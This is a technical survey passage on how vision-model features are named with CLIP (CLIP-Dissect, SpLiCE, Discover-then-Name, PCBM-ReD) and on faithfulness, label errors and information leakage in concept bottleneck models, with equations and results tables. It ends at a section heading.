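Network Dissection, an early naming method, compared the places where a neuron was active with outlines that people had drawn around objects, parts and colours, so it could only use concepts that somebody had outlined. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the outlines with CLIP's scores. It uses a set of unlabelled probe images and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every image against every word, as in the label-free CBM. The method also runs the images through the network and records how strongly each neuron responds to each image. It then names each neuron with the word whose scores best match that neuron's responses.

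Cosine similarity, the obvious way to compare the two lists of numbers, is a poor measure of a match. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each neuron stands for one class, so its correct name is known. With the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary, cosine similarity gave the correct name for 15.9% of the neurons. They suspect that it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron.

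Their own measure, SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and it found the right name for 95.0%. For each image $x$, a softmax over the vocabulary turns CLIP's scores into a share $q_m(x)$ for word $m$. The measure also assigns a probability $r_k(x)$ that the image belongs among the examples of what neuron $k$ detects. With $K$ neurons in the layer, the score of word $m$ is

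$$
s_k(m)=\log F_k(m)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}F_j(m)\Big),\qquad F_k(m)=\prod_{x}\big[1+r_k(x)\,(q_m(x)-1)\big]
$$

Oikarinen and Weng set $r_k(x)$ to 0.998 for the image with the highest activation and lower it to 0.97 for the image with the hundredth highest. They set it to zero for all other images, so each of those contributes a factor of 1. If $r_k(x)$ were 1, the factor would be $q_m(x)$, and a single image that did not fit a word could rule that word out. With the values they chose, no factor can fall below 0.002.

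The right-hand term in $s_k(m)$ penalises words that fit every neuron's images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $F$ for "bird" is 0.10 for one neuron and 0.08 on average across the layer, while $F$ for "crimson" is 0.04 for the neuron and 0.01 on average. "Bird" fits the neuron's images better, but "crimson" scores higher because its $F$ is 4 times the layer average, compared with 1.25 times for "bird".

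Probe images do not have to show a concept for CLIP-Dissect to name it. Using photographs from CIFAR-100, which has no dog or bird classes, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, which means that CLIP and the network gave similar responses to images that merely resembled a heron in some way. A good match between a word and a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the probe images contained the thing named.

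### Writing an image as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, put words to CLIP's whole image vector. Their vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, after removing near-duplicates. SpLiCE looks for the shortest list of words whose weighted sum points in almost the same direction as the image vector $\mathbf{z}$:

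$$
\min_{\mathbf{w}\ge 0}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{z}\cdot\frac{C\mathbf{w}}{\lVert C\mathbf{w}\rVert}\ge 1-\epsilon
$$

The columns of $C$ are the words' text vectors, $\mathbf{w}$ holds their weights, and $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_0$ counts the weights that are not zero. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem:

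$$
\min_{\mathbf{w}\ge 0}\lVert C\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{z}\rVert^2+2\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1
$$

Here $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to exactly zero. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 to 0.3 usually left 5 to 20 words per image with nonzero weights.

The weights cannot be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP does not place opposites in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.72 across 71 pairs of opposites. When they added "not" to a word, the new vector's cosine similarity to the original averaged 0.87. CLIP therefore provides no good name for a feature that responds to the absence of something.

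A word in the sum does not have to refer to something in the picture. For ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, the main words were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Together they describe the breed well, but the pictures show no poodles. For pictures of people in kimonos, "doll" was the seventh most common word, although all the people were real.

The sums also leave out much of the image vector. The rebuilt vectors often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than vectors built from a random dictionary, though they were much better for classifying objects. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the missing part to "noise" unrelated to the image's content. However, SpLiCE's very low accuracy on CUB in the comparison by Ozdemir and colleagues suggests that the missing part may include fine detail needed to tell birds apart.

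### The modality gap

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Some researchers attribute it to images containing more information than their captions. Bhalla and colleagues measured the gap on MSCOCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. The average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between images and about 0.3 between captions, but close to zero between images and captions.

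This is a problem for SpLiCE because nearly all text vectors share a component along their average direction. Non-negative weights can only add these components up, so a sum of words stays in the text region and cannot reach the image vector. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average from each kind of vector and rescale the results to unit length:

$$
\mathbf{z}=\frac{\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{img}}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{img}}\rVert},\qquad
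\mathbf{c}_j=\frac{\mathbf{t}_j-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{txt}}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}_j-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{txt}}\rVert}
$$

$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{img}}$ is the mean embedding of MSCOCO images, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{txt}}$ is the mean embedding of the vocabulary. After subtracting each mean from the corresponding embeddings, the average cosine similarity is about zero among image embeddings, among text embeddings, and between the two.

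The gap can also distort a simple search for the nearest word. Before rescaling, subtracting the average of $n$ image vectors changes the score of a word $\mathbf{t}$ as follows:

$$
(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{img}})\cdot\mathbf{t}=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}
$$

Centring subtracts each word's average score over all images from its score on a given image. Suppose a photograph of a woodpecker scores 0.23 for "flickr" and 0.21 for "woodpecker", and these words average 0.22 and 0.12 over many photographs (the numbers are invented). "Flickr" scores higher before centring, but "woodpecker" leads by 0.09 to 0.01 afterwards. When Bhalla and colleagues ran SpLiCE on the average image vector, it returned words including "flickr" and "posed". Such words suit photographs in general, so without centring their scores are inflated on every image.

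When Bhalla and colleagues left out the centring, classification got worse, the rebuilt vectors moved further from the originals, and the chosen words agreed less with human captions. But centring only lines up the averages, so it can't make the vector for "red wing" point towards photographs of red wings if CLIP has not learned that link. The choice of average probably matters too, because an average over everyday scenes does not remove what all bird photographs have in common. "Bird" and "feathers" could still be chosen over the words that distinguish one bird from another.

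### Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes any one name wrong for some of their images. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, try to separate these things with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For an image vector $\mathbf{a}$ from CLIP, the SAE computes

$$
\mathbf{u}=\text{ReLU}(W_E^{\top}\mathbf{a}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}=W_D^{\top}\mathbf{u}=\sum_{c}u_c\,\mathbf{p}_c
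$$

and training minimises

$$
\lVert\hat{\mathbf{a}}-\mathbf{a}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert_1
$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list $\mathbf{u}$ is much longer than $\mathbf{a}$, but the penalty keeps most of its entries at zero for any one image. Each entry $u_c$ has its own direction $\mathbf{p}_c$, and the SAE rebuilds the image vector by adding the active directions. Rao and colleagues trained it on images from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, without using the captions or any labels.

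Each direction then gets the word whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to $\mathbf{p}_c$, again from a list of 20,000 common English words. (The published formula uses "arg min", but the text makes clear that the word with the highest similarity is chosen.) The formula has no centring step. This is harmless if $\mathbf{p}_c$ contains nothing common to all photographs, but if it contains some of that shared component, words like "flickr" will get higher similarity scores.

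SpLiCE uses a fixed dictionary of text vectors, whereas Discover-then-Name learns its dictionary from images (*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, 2025). If the vocabulary has no word for a feature, SpLiCE has to spread the feature over other words or leave it out, while Discover-then-Name can find it but labels it with a word for something else.

### Splitting a score by layer, head and patch

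*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) breaks a single CLIP score into parts. The method applies to CLIP's vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a vector. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from the patches, and a linear map $P$ turns its final state into the image vector. Every layer adds to the class token, so the image vector is a sum of the layers' contributions, each mapped by $P$.

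Within a layer, several attention heads work side by side. Head $h$ in layer $l$ computes a vector $\mathbf{v}_i^{l,h}$ for each token $i$ and adds these to the class token with attention weights $\alpha_i^{l,h}$. If $W^{l,h}$ is the head's output map, then in the notation of Kazmierczak and colleagues, slightly simplified, the contribution of one token through one head is

$$
\mathbf{m}_{i,l,h}=P\,W^{l,h}\big(\alpha_i^{l,h}\,\mathbf{v}_i^{l,h}\big)
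$$

A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the score of a phrase $\mathbf{t}$ splits in the same way:

$$
\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\mathbf{m}_{i,l,h}\cdot\mathbf{t}+\varepsilon
$$

The remainder $\varepsilon$ contains the class token's starting value and the contributions of each layer's multi-layer perceptron. For a ViT-B/16 encoder with images 224 pixels wide, the triple sum has 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 terms. Summing them over layers and heads gives one number per patch, which makes a heat map for the phrase. Summing them over patches shows how much each head contributed.

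Gandelsman and colleagues describe a head in words by collecting its outputs over many images and searching a large pool of phrases for the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in those outputs. They then remove that direction from the outputs and repeat the search, which gives each head a list of phrases. For some heads, most of the phrases concern one kind of property, such as shape or location.

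The decomposition is arithmetically exact, but a bright patch on the wing in the heat map doesn't prove that the score came from the wing. By the later layers, each patch's vector contains information from other patches. Kazmierczak and colleagues also point out that some tokens in vision transformers store information about the whole image, so their position means little. Their method for locating concepts, CHILI, builds on this decomposition.

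### Letting language models write the names

A list of single words has no entry for a concept such as "white belly with black markings". PCBM-ReD, the method in *Concepts from Representations*, gets longer names from language models. It trains an SAE on CLIP's image vectors and collects the images that activate each direction most. A multimodal model, Llama 3.2, then describes the features in each image that identify its class. DeepSeek-V3 condenses these descriptions into candidate phrases and rates each phrase from 1 to 10, giving high scores to concepts that are visible, help separate the classes, and don't rely on the background. In the paper's bird example, "white bellies" gets 8 and "aquatic environment" gets 3.

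This process can produce features that are not visible in the photograph. In the same example, the multimodal model first names the species, a gadwall, and is then asked which visual features led to that conclusion. Its answer can draw on what it has learned about gadwalls in general, including marks that are out of view. GPT-3's lists have the same problem, although the multimodal model, unlike GPT-3, is given the picture.

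PCBM-ReD then chooses a set of phrases whose text vectors can rebuild the image vectors of $N$ sample images with the least error. If $R$ is the matrix with the chosen text vectors as its rows, it minimises

$$
\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}_i}\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-R^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta}_i\rVert^2
$$

PCBM-ReD selects phrases with a greedy algorithm that adds one at a time and skips any whose vector is a combination of those already chosen. Like SpLiCE, it then represents each image vector as a weighted sum of a few phrase vectors and uses the weights as concept scores. The classifier uses only this sum, so it ignores any part of the image vector that the sum doesn't capture.

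The SAE's directions are used only to group the images from which the language models suggest phrases, while these scores use CLIP's text vectors. A phrase could therefore describe its group of images perfectly and still have a text vector that tracks something else. The equations also allow negative weights, which help the sum cross the modality gap but again raise the problem of interpreting "minus white belly".

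With CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, PCBM-ReD reached 84.8% accuracy on CUB, compared with 84.5% for a linear classifier on the original image vectors. This is a good result for a CBM, but it follows largely from the design, because any set of phrases that closely reconstructs the image vectors will preserve most of their accuracy, whether or not the phrases are good labels.

### Testing the names

Naming a feature with the nearest word in a vocabulary always produces a name, even when the feature has no clear meaning. CLIP-Dissect named one neuron in an early layer of an ImageNet network "music", although neither human annotators nor MILAN, a model trained to describe neurons, could find a clear concept for it. A naming method therefore needs a way to leave a feature unnamed.

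Oikarinen and Weng used human ratings to set a minimum match score for accepting a neuron's name. Two people looked at the ten images that most activated each of 500 randomly chosen neurons and rated whether the name fitted, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. The average was 0.655. The cut-off was the lowest match score above which names averaged at least 0.75. About 70% of the neurons in a scene classifier and 78% in an ImageNet classifier passed. Names below the cut-off still averaged 0.53, so the match score separates good names from bad ones only roughly. Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern for SAE directions. People usually saw a common theme in a direction's top images when the cosine between the direction and its word was high, but often saw none when it was low.

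Ratings of this kind tend to make the names look more accurate than they are. When Oikarinen and Weng repeated their study with crowdworkers on a scale from 1 to 5, CLIP-Dissect's names averaged 3.57, but randomly chosen words still averaged 2.61. The raters also saw only the ten images that activated each neuron most strongly, so their ratings are little evidence of what a moderate activation means. Images drawn from the top 0.1% of a neuron's activations matched its name well, while those from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things.

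When concepts occur together, a neuron's top images also can't show which one it detects. CLIP-Dissect named one neuron "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. Human annotators made the same mistake with the blue neuron. The final layer, where accuracy was 95.0%, avoids this ambiguity because training had assigned each neuron to one class and the right name was on the list. Neither condition is guaranteed for a feature inside the network.

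A stricter test uses the name to predict something new. Oikarinen and Weng took the neuron that contributed most to each prediction of an ImageNet classifier and guessed the predicted class from that neuron's name alone. They were right for 10.3% of the images, compared with 3.4% for names from Network Dissection and 2.3% for names from MILAN. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the names do carry information about the class. This task is still easier than predicting how strongly a neuron will respond to a new image, which would test the name over the neuron's whole range of activations.

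Researchers can also change a named feature and measure the effect. Bhalla and colleagues removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from SpLiCE's sums for the CelebA face photographs. Accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The effect was specific, but part of it follows from the method. CLIP recognises glasses by comparing the image vector with a text vector for glasses, so removing nearly the same text vector from the sum is bound to lower the score.

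Rao and colleagues ran a more informative test on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images always show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, while its test images show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. They trained a classifier on the named SAE directions and kept only the concepts related to birds. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land, and from 71.3% to 86.6% for landbirds on water. Removing the bird concepts instead lowered both accuracies to below 29%. This is good evidence that the directions can separate birds from backgrounds, but that distinction is much coarser than one between two bill shapes.

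The choice of vocabulary can change a name completely. Rao and colleagues found two SAE directions that were both named "bridges". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each direction got the correct name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known bridge of each type. With no suitable word on the list, the method assigned the names of associated places, and a reader couldn't tell from the names alone that they were substitutes. A longer list helps on average. For final-layer neurons, the similarity between CLIP-Dissect's names and the true class names, as measured by a separate language model, rose from 0.42 with 3,000 words to 0.53 with 20,000. It reached 0.97 when the list contained only the class names themselves.

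Narrow features are especially prone to this problem. The standard lists in CLIP-Dissect and Discover-then-Name contain only single words, and SpLiCE's terms are at most two words long. Bhalla and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, are hard to describe in so few words, and accuracy rose significantly when they added the class names to the vocabulary. SpLiCE also selected nouns far more often than adjectives. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a noun can stand in for several properties at once, as "lemon" does for "yellow" and "fruit". For birds, a species name could similarly take the place of a separate term for wing colour.

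There is little direct evidence on how accurate the names are for such features. Rao and colleagues compared SAE names with human labels on SUN Attributes, a dataset of scenes, using its attributes as the vocabulary. The overlap (the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either) was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% when they scored the images directly with CLIP, so going through the SAE did not improve the labels. They suggest fine-grained classification with larger SAEs as future work.

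Comparing these names with expert labels is difficult because the concepts to be named depend on the features found. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested several CLIP-based CBMs against expert annotations in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* but left out Discover-then-Name because its vocabulary cannot be fixed in advance. *Concepts from Representations* includes birds in its human study, where 39 volunteers rated whether the top concepts were visible, described the image and had a causal link to the prediction. PCBM-ReD's concepts did better than those written by a language model without access to the images. However, the volunteers judged whole explanations, so their ratings cannot show whether the score for "white bellies" depends on the belly. If a direction's top ten images all show red-headed woodpeckers, raters could reasonably accept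 "woodpecker", "crimson" or "red head" as its name.

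## Why task accuracy cannot show that concepts are grounded

High task accuracy does not show that a CBM's concept scores describe the image correctly, even though the final classifier receives only those scores. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this with meaningless concepts, each an unnamed random direction in the feature space of a trained image model. They trained only the final linear classifier.

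On CIFAR-100, with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder as the image model, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Real concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random directions, whether they came from ConceptNet, GPT-3 or Broden, a collection of images with labelled objects, parts, textures and colours. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 and CUB. The same effect probably explains how Tapli and colleagues got over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with random strings as concepts.

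### How a classifier can use meaningless concepts

Suppose an image model has two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a good classifier scores some class as $3a_1+a_2$. We can replace the features with two arbitrary mixtures, $c_1=a_1+a_2$ and $c_2=a_1-a_2$. A classifier that receives only the mixtures can score the class as $2c_1+c_2$, which equals $3a_1+a_2$. The two classifiers make identical predictions, whatever names we give $c_1$ and $c_2$.

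Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. They start from a linear score with weights $\mathbf{w}$ on $d$ features and approximate it with a linear score on $k$ random mixtures of those features. The expected squared error of the best approximation satisfies

$$
E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 & k<d\\[4pt] 0 & k\ge d\end{cases}
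$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. If an image model has 512 features, 512 random concepts therefore lose nothing.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that fewer can be enough. They assume that the feature vectors $\mathbf{a}$ of real images fill only a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is much smaller than $d$. Every feature vector can then be written as $\mathbf{a}=U\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $U$ span the subspace and $\mathbf{z}$ has $m$ entries. With a random matrix $P$ of $K$ rows, the concept scores are $\mathbf{c}=P\mathbf{a}=PU\mathbf{z}$. If $K$ is at least $m$, these equations determine $\mathbf{z}$ with probability one, and the features can be recovered exactly:

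$$
\mathbf{a}=U(PU)^{\dagger}\mathbf{c}
$$

The pseudoinverse, written $\dagger$, solves the equations for $\mathbf{z}$. If the original classifier is linear with weights $W_g$, a linear classifier with weights $W_gU(PU)^{\dagger}$ on the concept scores makes the same predictions.

Real feature vectors do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, so the exact result covers only an idealised case. Schmalwasser and colleagues also discuss the more realistic case of a curved surface. Random projections still roughly preserve distances there if $K$ is sufficiently larger than $m$, but recovering the features may take a nonlinear classifier. Their experiments suggest that the exact result is still a fair approximation, because a linear decoder recovered the features more closely as they added random concepts.

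The same algebra applies if the rows of $P$ are CLIP's text vectors for "red wing", "hooked bill" and several hundred other phrases instead of random directions. As long as these vectors point in enough different directions, the final classifier can recover the image features by treating the scores as a system of equations. It would then reach the same accuracy whether or not the score for "red wing" had anything to do with wings.

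This kind of recovery usually needs many scores, so Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many each class may use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. The table gives accuracy on CUB at an NEC of 5. Their own model, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from an object detector.

| Concepts | CLIP ResNet-50 features | ResNet-18 features |
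|---|---|---|
| 512 random directions | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 42.0% | not applicable |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP's features, all three sets of named concepts beat the random ones. With ResNet-18 features, random directions beat the label-free CBM by 15 percentage points, even with only five concepts per species. One likely reason is that the ResNet-18 features already separate the species well, since a sparse classifier without concepts reaches 76.0% on them. A low NEC therefore makes accuracy more informative but does not guarantee that the concepts mean anything.

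If a model is trained without a limit on how many concepts it uses, an explanation that lists only its top five would leave out much of what decides the prediction. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per species on CUB, 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's.

### Which label errors do harm

If accuracy cannot show whether concepts are right, researchers have to examine the concept layer itself. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this layer faithful if it fits the true concept labels as closely as possible on the images of the task. Faithfulness is weaker than grounding, because a layer that correctly predicts "red wing" from the bird's head would also qualify. But it can show precisely whether a layer trained on CLIP's labels, some of them wrong, still learns what it would have learned from the right ones.

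Take one concept, and let $\mathbf{f}$ be an image's feature vector, $c^*$ the true label, $\tilde c$ CLIP's label and $\hat c=\boldsymbol\theta\cdot\mathbf{f}$ the prediction of the concept layer. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(\hat c-c)^2$, the gradient with respect to $\boldsymbol\theta$ is the average of $(\hat c-c)\,\mathbf{f}$ over the images. Training on CLIP's labels ends where this gradient is zero:

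$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c-\tilde c)\,\mathbf{f}\big]=0
$$

At the same $\boldsymbol\theta$, the gradient for the true labels is

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c-c^*)\,\mathbf{f}\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c-\tilde c)\,\mathbf{f}\big]}_{0}+\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c-c^*)\,\mathbf{f}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\mathbf{f}\big]
$$

where $\delta=\tilde c-c^*$ is the error in CLIP's label. If the average of error times activation is zero for every feature, training on the true labels would leave $\boldsymbol\theta$ where it is. The errors have then done no harm, however many there are.

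Four images and a single feature are enough to see the difference:

| Image | Activation | Scattered errors | Product | Systematic errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0** | | **0.5** |

The scattered errors make all four labels wrong, but the products cancel and the learned weight is the same as with correct labels. The systematic errors affect only two labels but raise the weight by 0.5. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts "boat" whenever it detects water. If the activation is +1 for water and −1 for land, the systematic column corresponds to labelling two empty stretches of water as boats. The concept layer then learns to use water as evidence of a boat.

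The derivation assumes a linear concept layer trained to minimum loss without a penalty on the weights. It holds for squared loss and for cross-entropy with a logistic output. The label-free CBM's loss compares cubed scores, so the condition is only a guide for that model.

Random flips of yes-or-no labels do not meet the condition exactly either. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the average label is 0.25 where the concept is absent and 0.75 where it is present. The errors therefore depend on the true label, so they correlate with any feature that tracks the concept. They pull predictions towards 0.5 but leave them on the correct side of it, so the layer can still give the right answer.

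### A test with known concepts

Checking this requires data with reliable concept labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The image model was a small convolutional network trained to identify objects in pictures containing several. The task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes.

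They trained concept layers on labels from different sources and evaluated each layer in three ways. Concept accuracy compares the layer's outputs with the true concepts. Task accuracy is the accuracy of a final classifier trained on those outputs. The third measure replaces this classifier with an oracle rule, the best possible rule for predicting classes from true concepts. The rule cannot adapt to wrong concepts, so its accuracy falls when the concepts do not have their stated meaning.

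| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Oracle rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

DINOv3 is a recent image encoder that, like CLIP, can score images against text. Grounding DINO is an object detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes, and a concept counts as present if the detector draws a sufficiently confident box for it. The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not show which concepts were wrong.

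Comparing CLIP's labeling errors with random noise supports the argument about systematic errors. With random noise in a quarter of its labels, the layer still learned almost the right concepts. The layer trained on CLIP's labels reproduced 79% of those labels but matched the true concepts only 56% of the time, so it had also learned CLIP's mistakes.

CLIP's scores were still far from random, since the oracle rule was right 54% of the time using them, compared with about 3% for guessing among 36 classes. DINOv3 had almost the same concept accuracy as CLIP, but the oracle rule did much better with it. This is plausibly because concept accuracy depends on where the cut-off between yes and no is set for each score, while the oracle rule may need only the right shape, colour and texture to score higher than the wrong ones.

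Grounding DINO shows the opposite combination. It often failed to detect concepts that were present, but most concepts are absent from any one picture. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, there are at least ten concepts and each picture has three. A layer that marked every concept absent would then be right at least 70% of the time, but it would give the oracle rule no information about the class.

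Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured how strongly each labeller's errors correlated with the image model's features. The average absolute correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. That choice is hard to defend because the differences are small and the oracle rule did far worse with Grounding DINO's concepts than with the others. The correlation also does not reflect how large the errors are, so on its own it is a poor way to choose a labeller.

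The low figures for CLIP and Grounding DINO come from Elements, which consists of geometric shapes on white backgrounds. These are far from the natural images on which the models were trained, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failures to this difference. The figures therefore don't measure how well the models do on photographs, or how well CLIP's labels match experts' labels on real images.

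A smaller check on CUB suggests that systematic errors also occur with photographs, not just drawings. For the first 50 CUB attributes, the errors of all three labellers correlated significantly with the image model's features, while randomly flipping 40% of the labels produced no greater number of significant correlations than expected by chance. However, with thousands of photographs, even a weak correlation can be significant. The human labels on CUB also contain errors, so in some disagreements the human label may be the wrong one.

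Human labels can cause the same problem when they come from a different set of images. When the concept layer was trained on correctly labeled abstract patterns instead of pictures of objects, its concept accuracy on Elements was 0.77. The trained classifier still scored 1.00, while the oracle rule scored 0.21. A post-hoc CBM runs this risk if it learns "striped" from a general image collection and then applies it to birds.

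This risk can be estimated without concept labels for the birds. Researchers train a second classifier to tell the two image collections apart by their features. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated divergence is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is about 0 for identical collections and 2 for fully separable ones. Across pairs of image sets in Elements, this estimate correlated above 0.9 with the accuracy that the concept layers lost when moved from one set to the other.

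### What the CUB labels can support

Real photographs have no oracle rule, and on CUB even the meaning of a correct concept is uncertain, because species-level and per-image labels agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Annotator uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement. When Saralajew and colleagues audited the labels and kept only those workers had marked as definite, agreement rose only to about 84%, although this removed nearly half of the pairs. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker had seen a concept that the species label marks as absent.

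High concept accuracy on species-level labels can be misleading. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on species-level labels, it matched 95% of those labels but only 81% of the per-image labels.

They then tested how well several kinds of classifier could identify the species from the per-image labels for the usual 112 concepts, without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time. Random guessing among 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time, so the labels carry plenty of information, but reported accuracies for widely used CBMs are over 70%.

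Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a rough reference point, because a model that reasons legitimately from the concepts could score higher. One worker labelled each image, sometimes wrongly, and a yes-or-no label for "red wing" omits the exact shade, which a model could measure. A model that scores far above 37.5% may be using legitimate detail that the labels omit or information unrelated to the named concepts, and its accuracy does not show which.

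### Information in the scores that the concepts do not express

Researchers call class information of the unintended kind leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separate two forms and propose a measure for each. In concepts-task leakage, a concept's score carries more information about the class than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, the score carries more information about another concept than the true concept does. If $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's version of it and $Y$ the class, the two conditions are

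$$
I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j)
$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A true yes or no for "red wing" carries at most one bit, and telling 200 equally common species apart takes about 7.6 bits. A continuous score can carry more than one bit. If the "red wing" score were 0.91 for every cardinal and 0.93 for every summer tanager, both birds would count as having red wings, but the second decimal would still distinguish the two species.

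Leakage and unfaithfulness can occur separately. On Elements, the concept layer trained on correct labels made no errors, yet by one leakage measure the trained classifier still used extra information in the layer's scores. The oracle rule cannot use that information, so by the same measure it shows no leakage even when the concepts are wrong.

Rounding the scores to yes or no hardly helps with species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the scores of a CBM with a ResNet-18 backbone and recovered the species 69.0% of the time. After rounding, they still recovered it 68.5% of the time, because 112 yes-or-no values can be enough to identify a species. When the CBM was trained on per-image labels, rounding reduced the figure from 57.2% to 52.1%.

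Some models don't use their concept scores to make the final prediction. A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a short vector as well as a visible score, and its final classifier uses the vectors. With species-level labels, the CEM in the audit was right 76.9% of the time, but the visible scores supported only 69.7% accuracy. With per-image labels, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. A person reading the scores would therefore miss much of what determined the prediction.

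To find out where the class information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the image each concept could draw on. A standard ResNet-50 combines information from most or all of the image, while a BagNet computes each feature from one small square patch. They scored each concept by the highest cosine similarity between its learned direction and the features at any position. All the models in the table learned from species-level labels.

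| Image model | What each feature depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy recoverable from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores carry about as much species information as the concept labels. Most of the extra information in the ResNet's scores therefore seems to come from combining distant parts of the image. Some of it may be legitimate, since a small patch cannot show the shape of a long tail or a pattern that covers the whole wing. The two networks also differ in more than patch size, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge.

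Training on the class labels also added species information to the concept scores. When BagNet-33 was trained to predict concepts and species together, the accuracy of predicting species from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. The model had therefore improved on species accuracy, the usual measure, even though it predicted the concepts less accurately.

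### Local evidence from the wrong part

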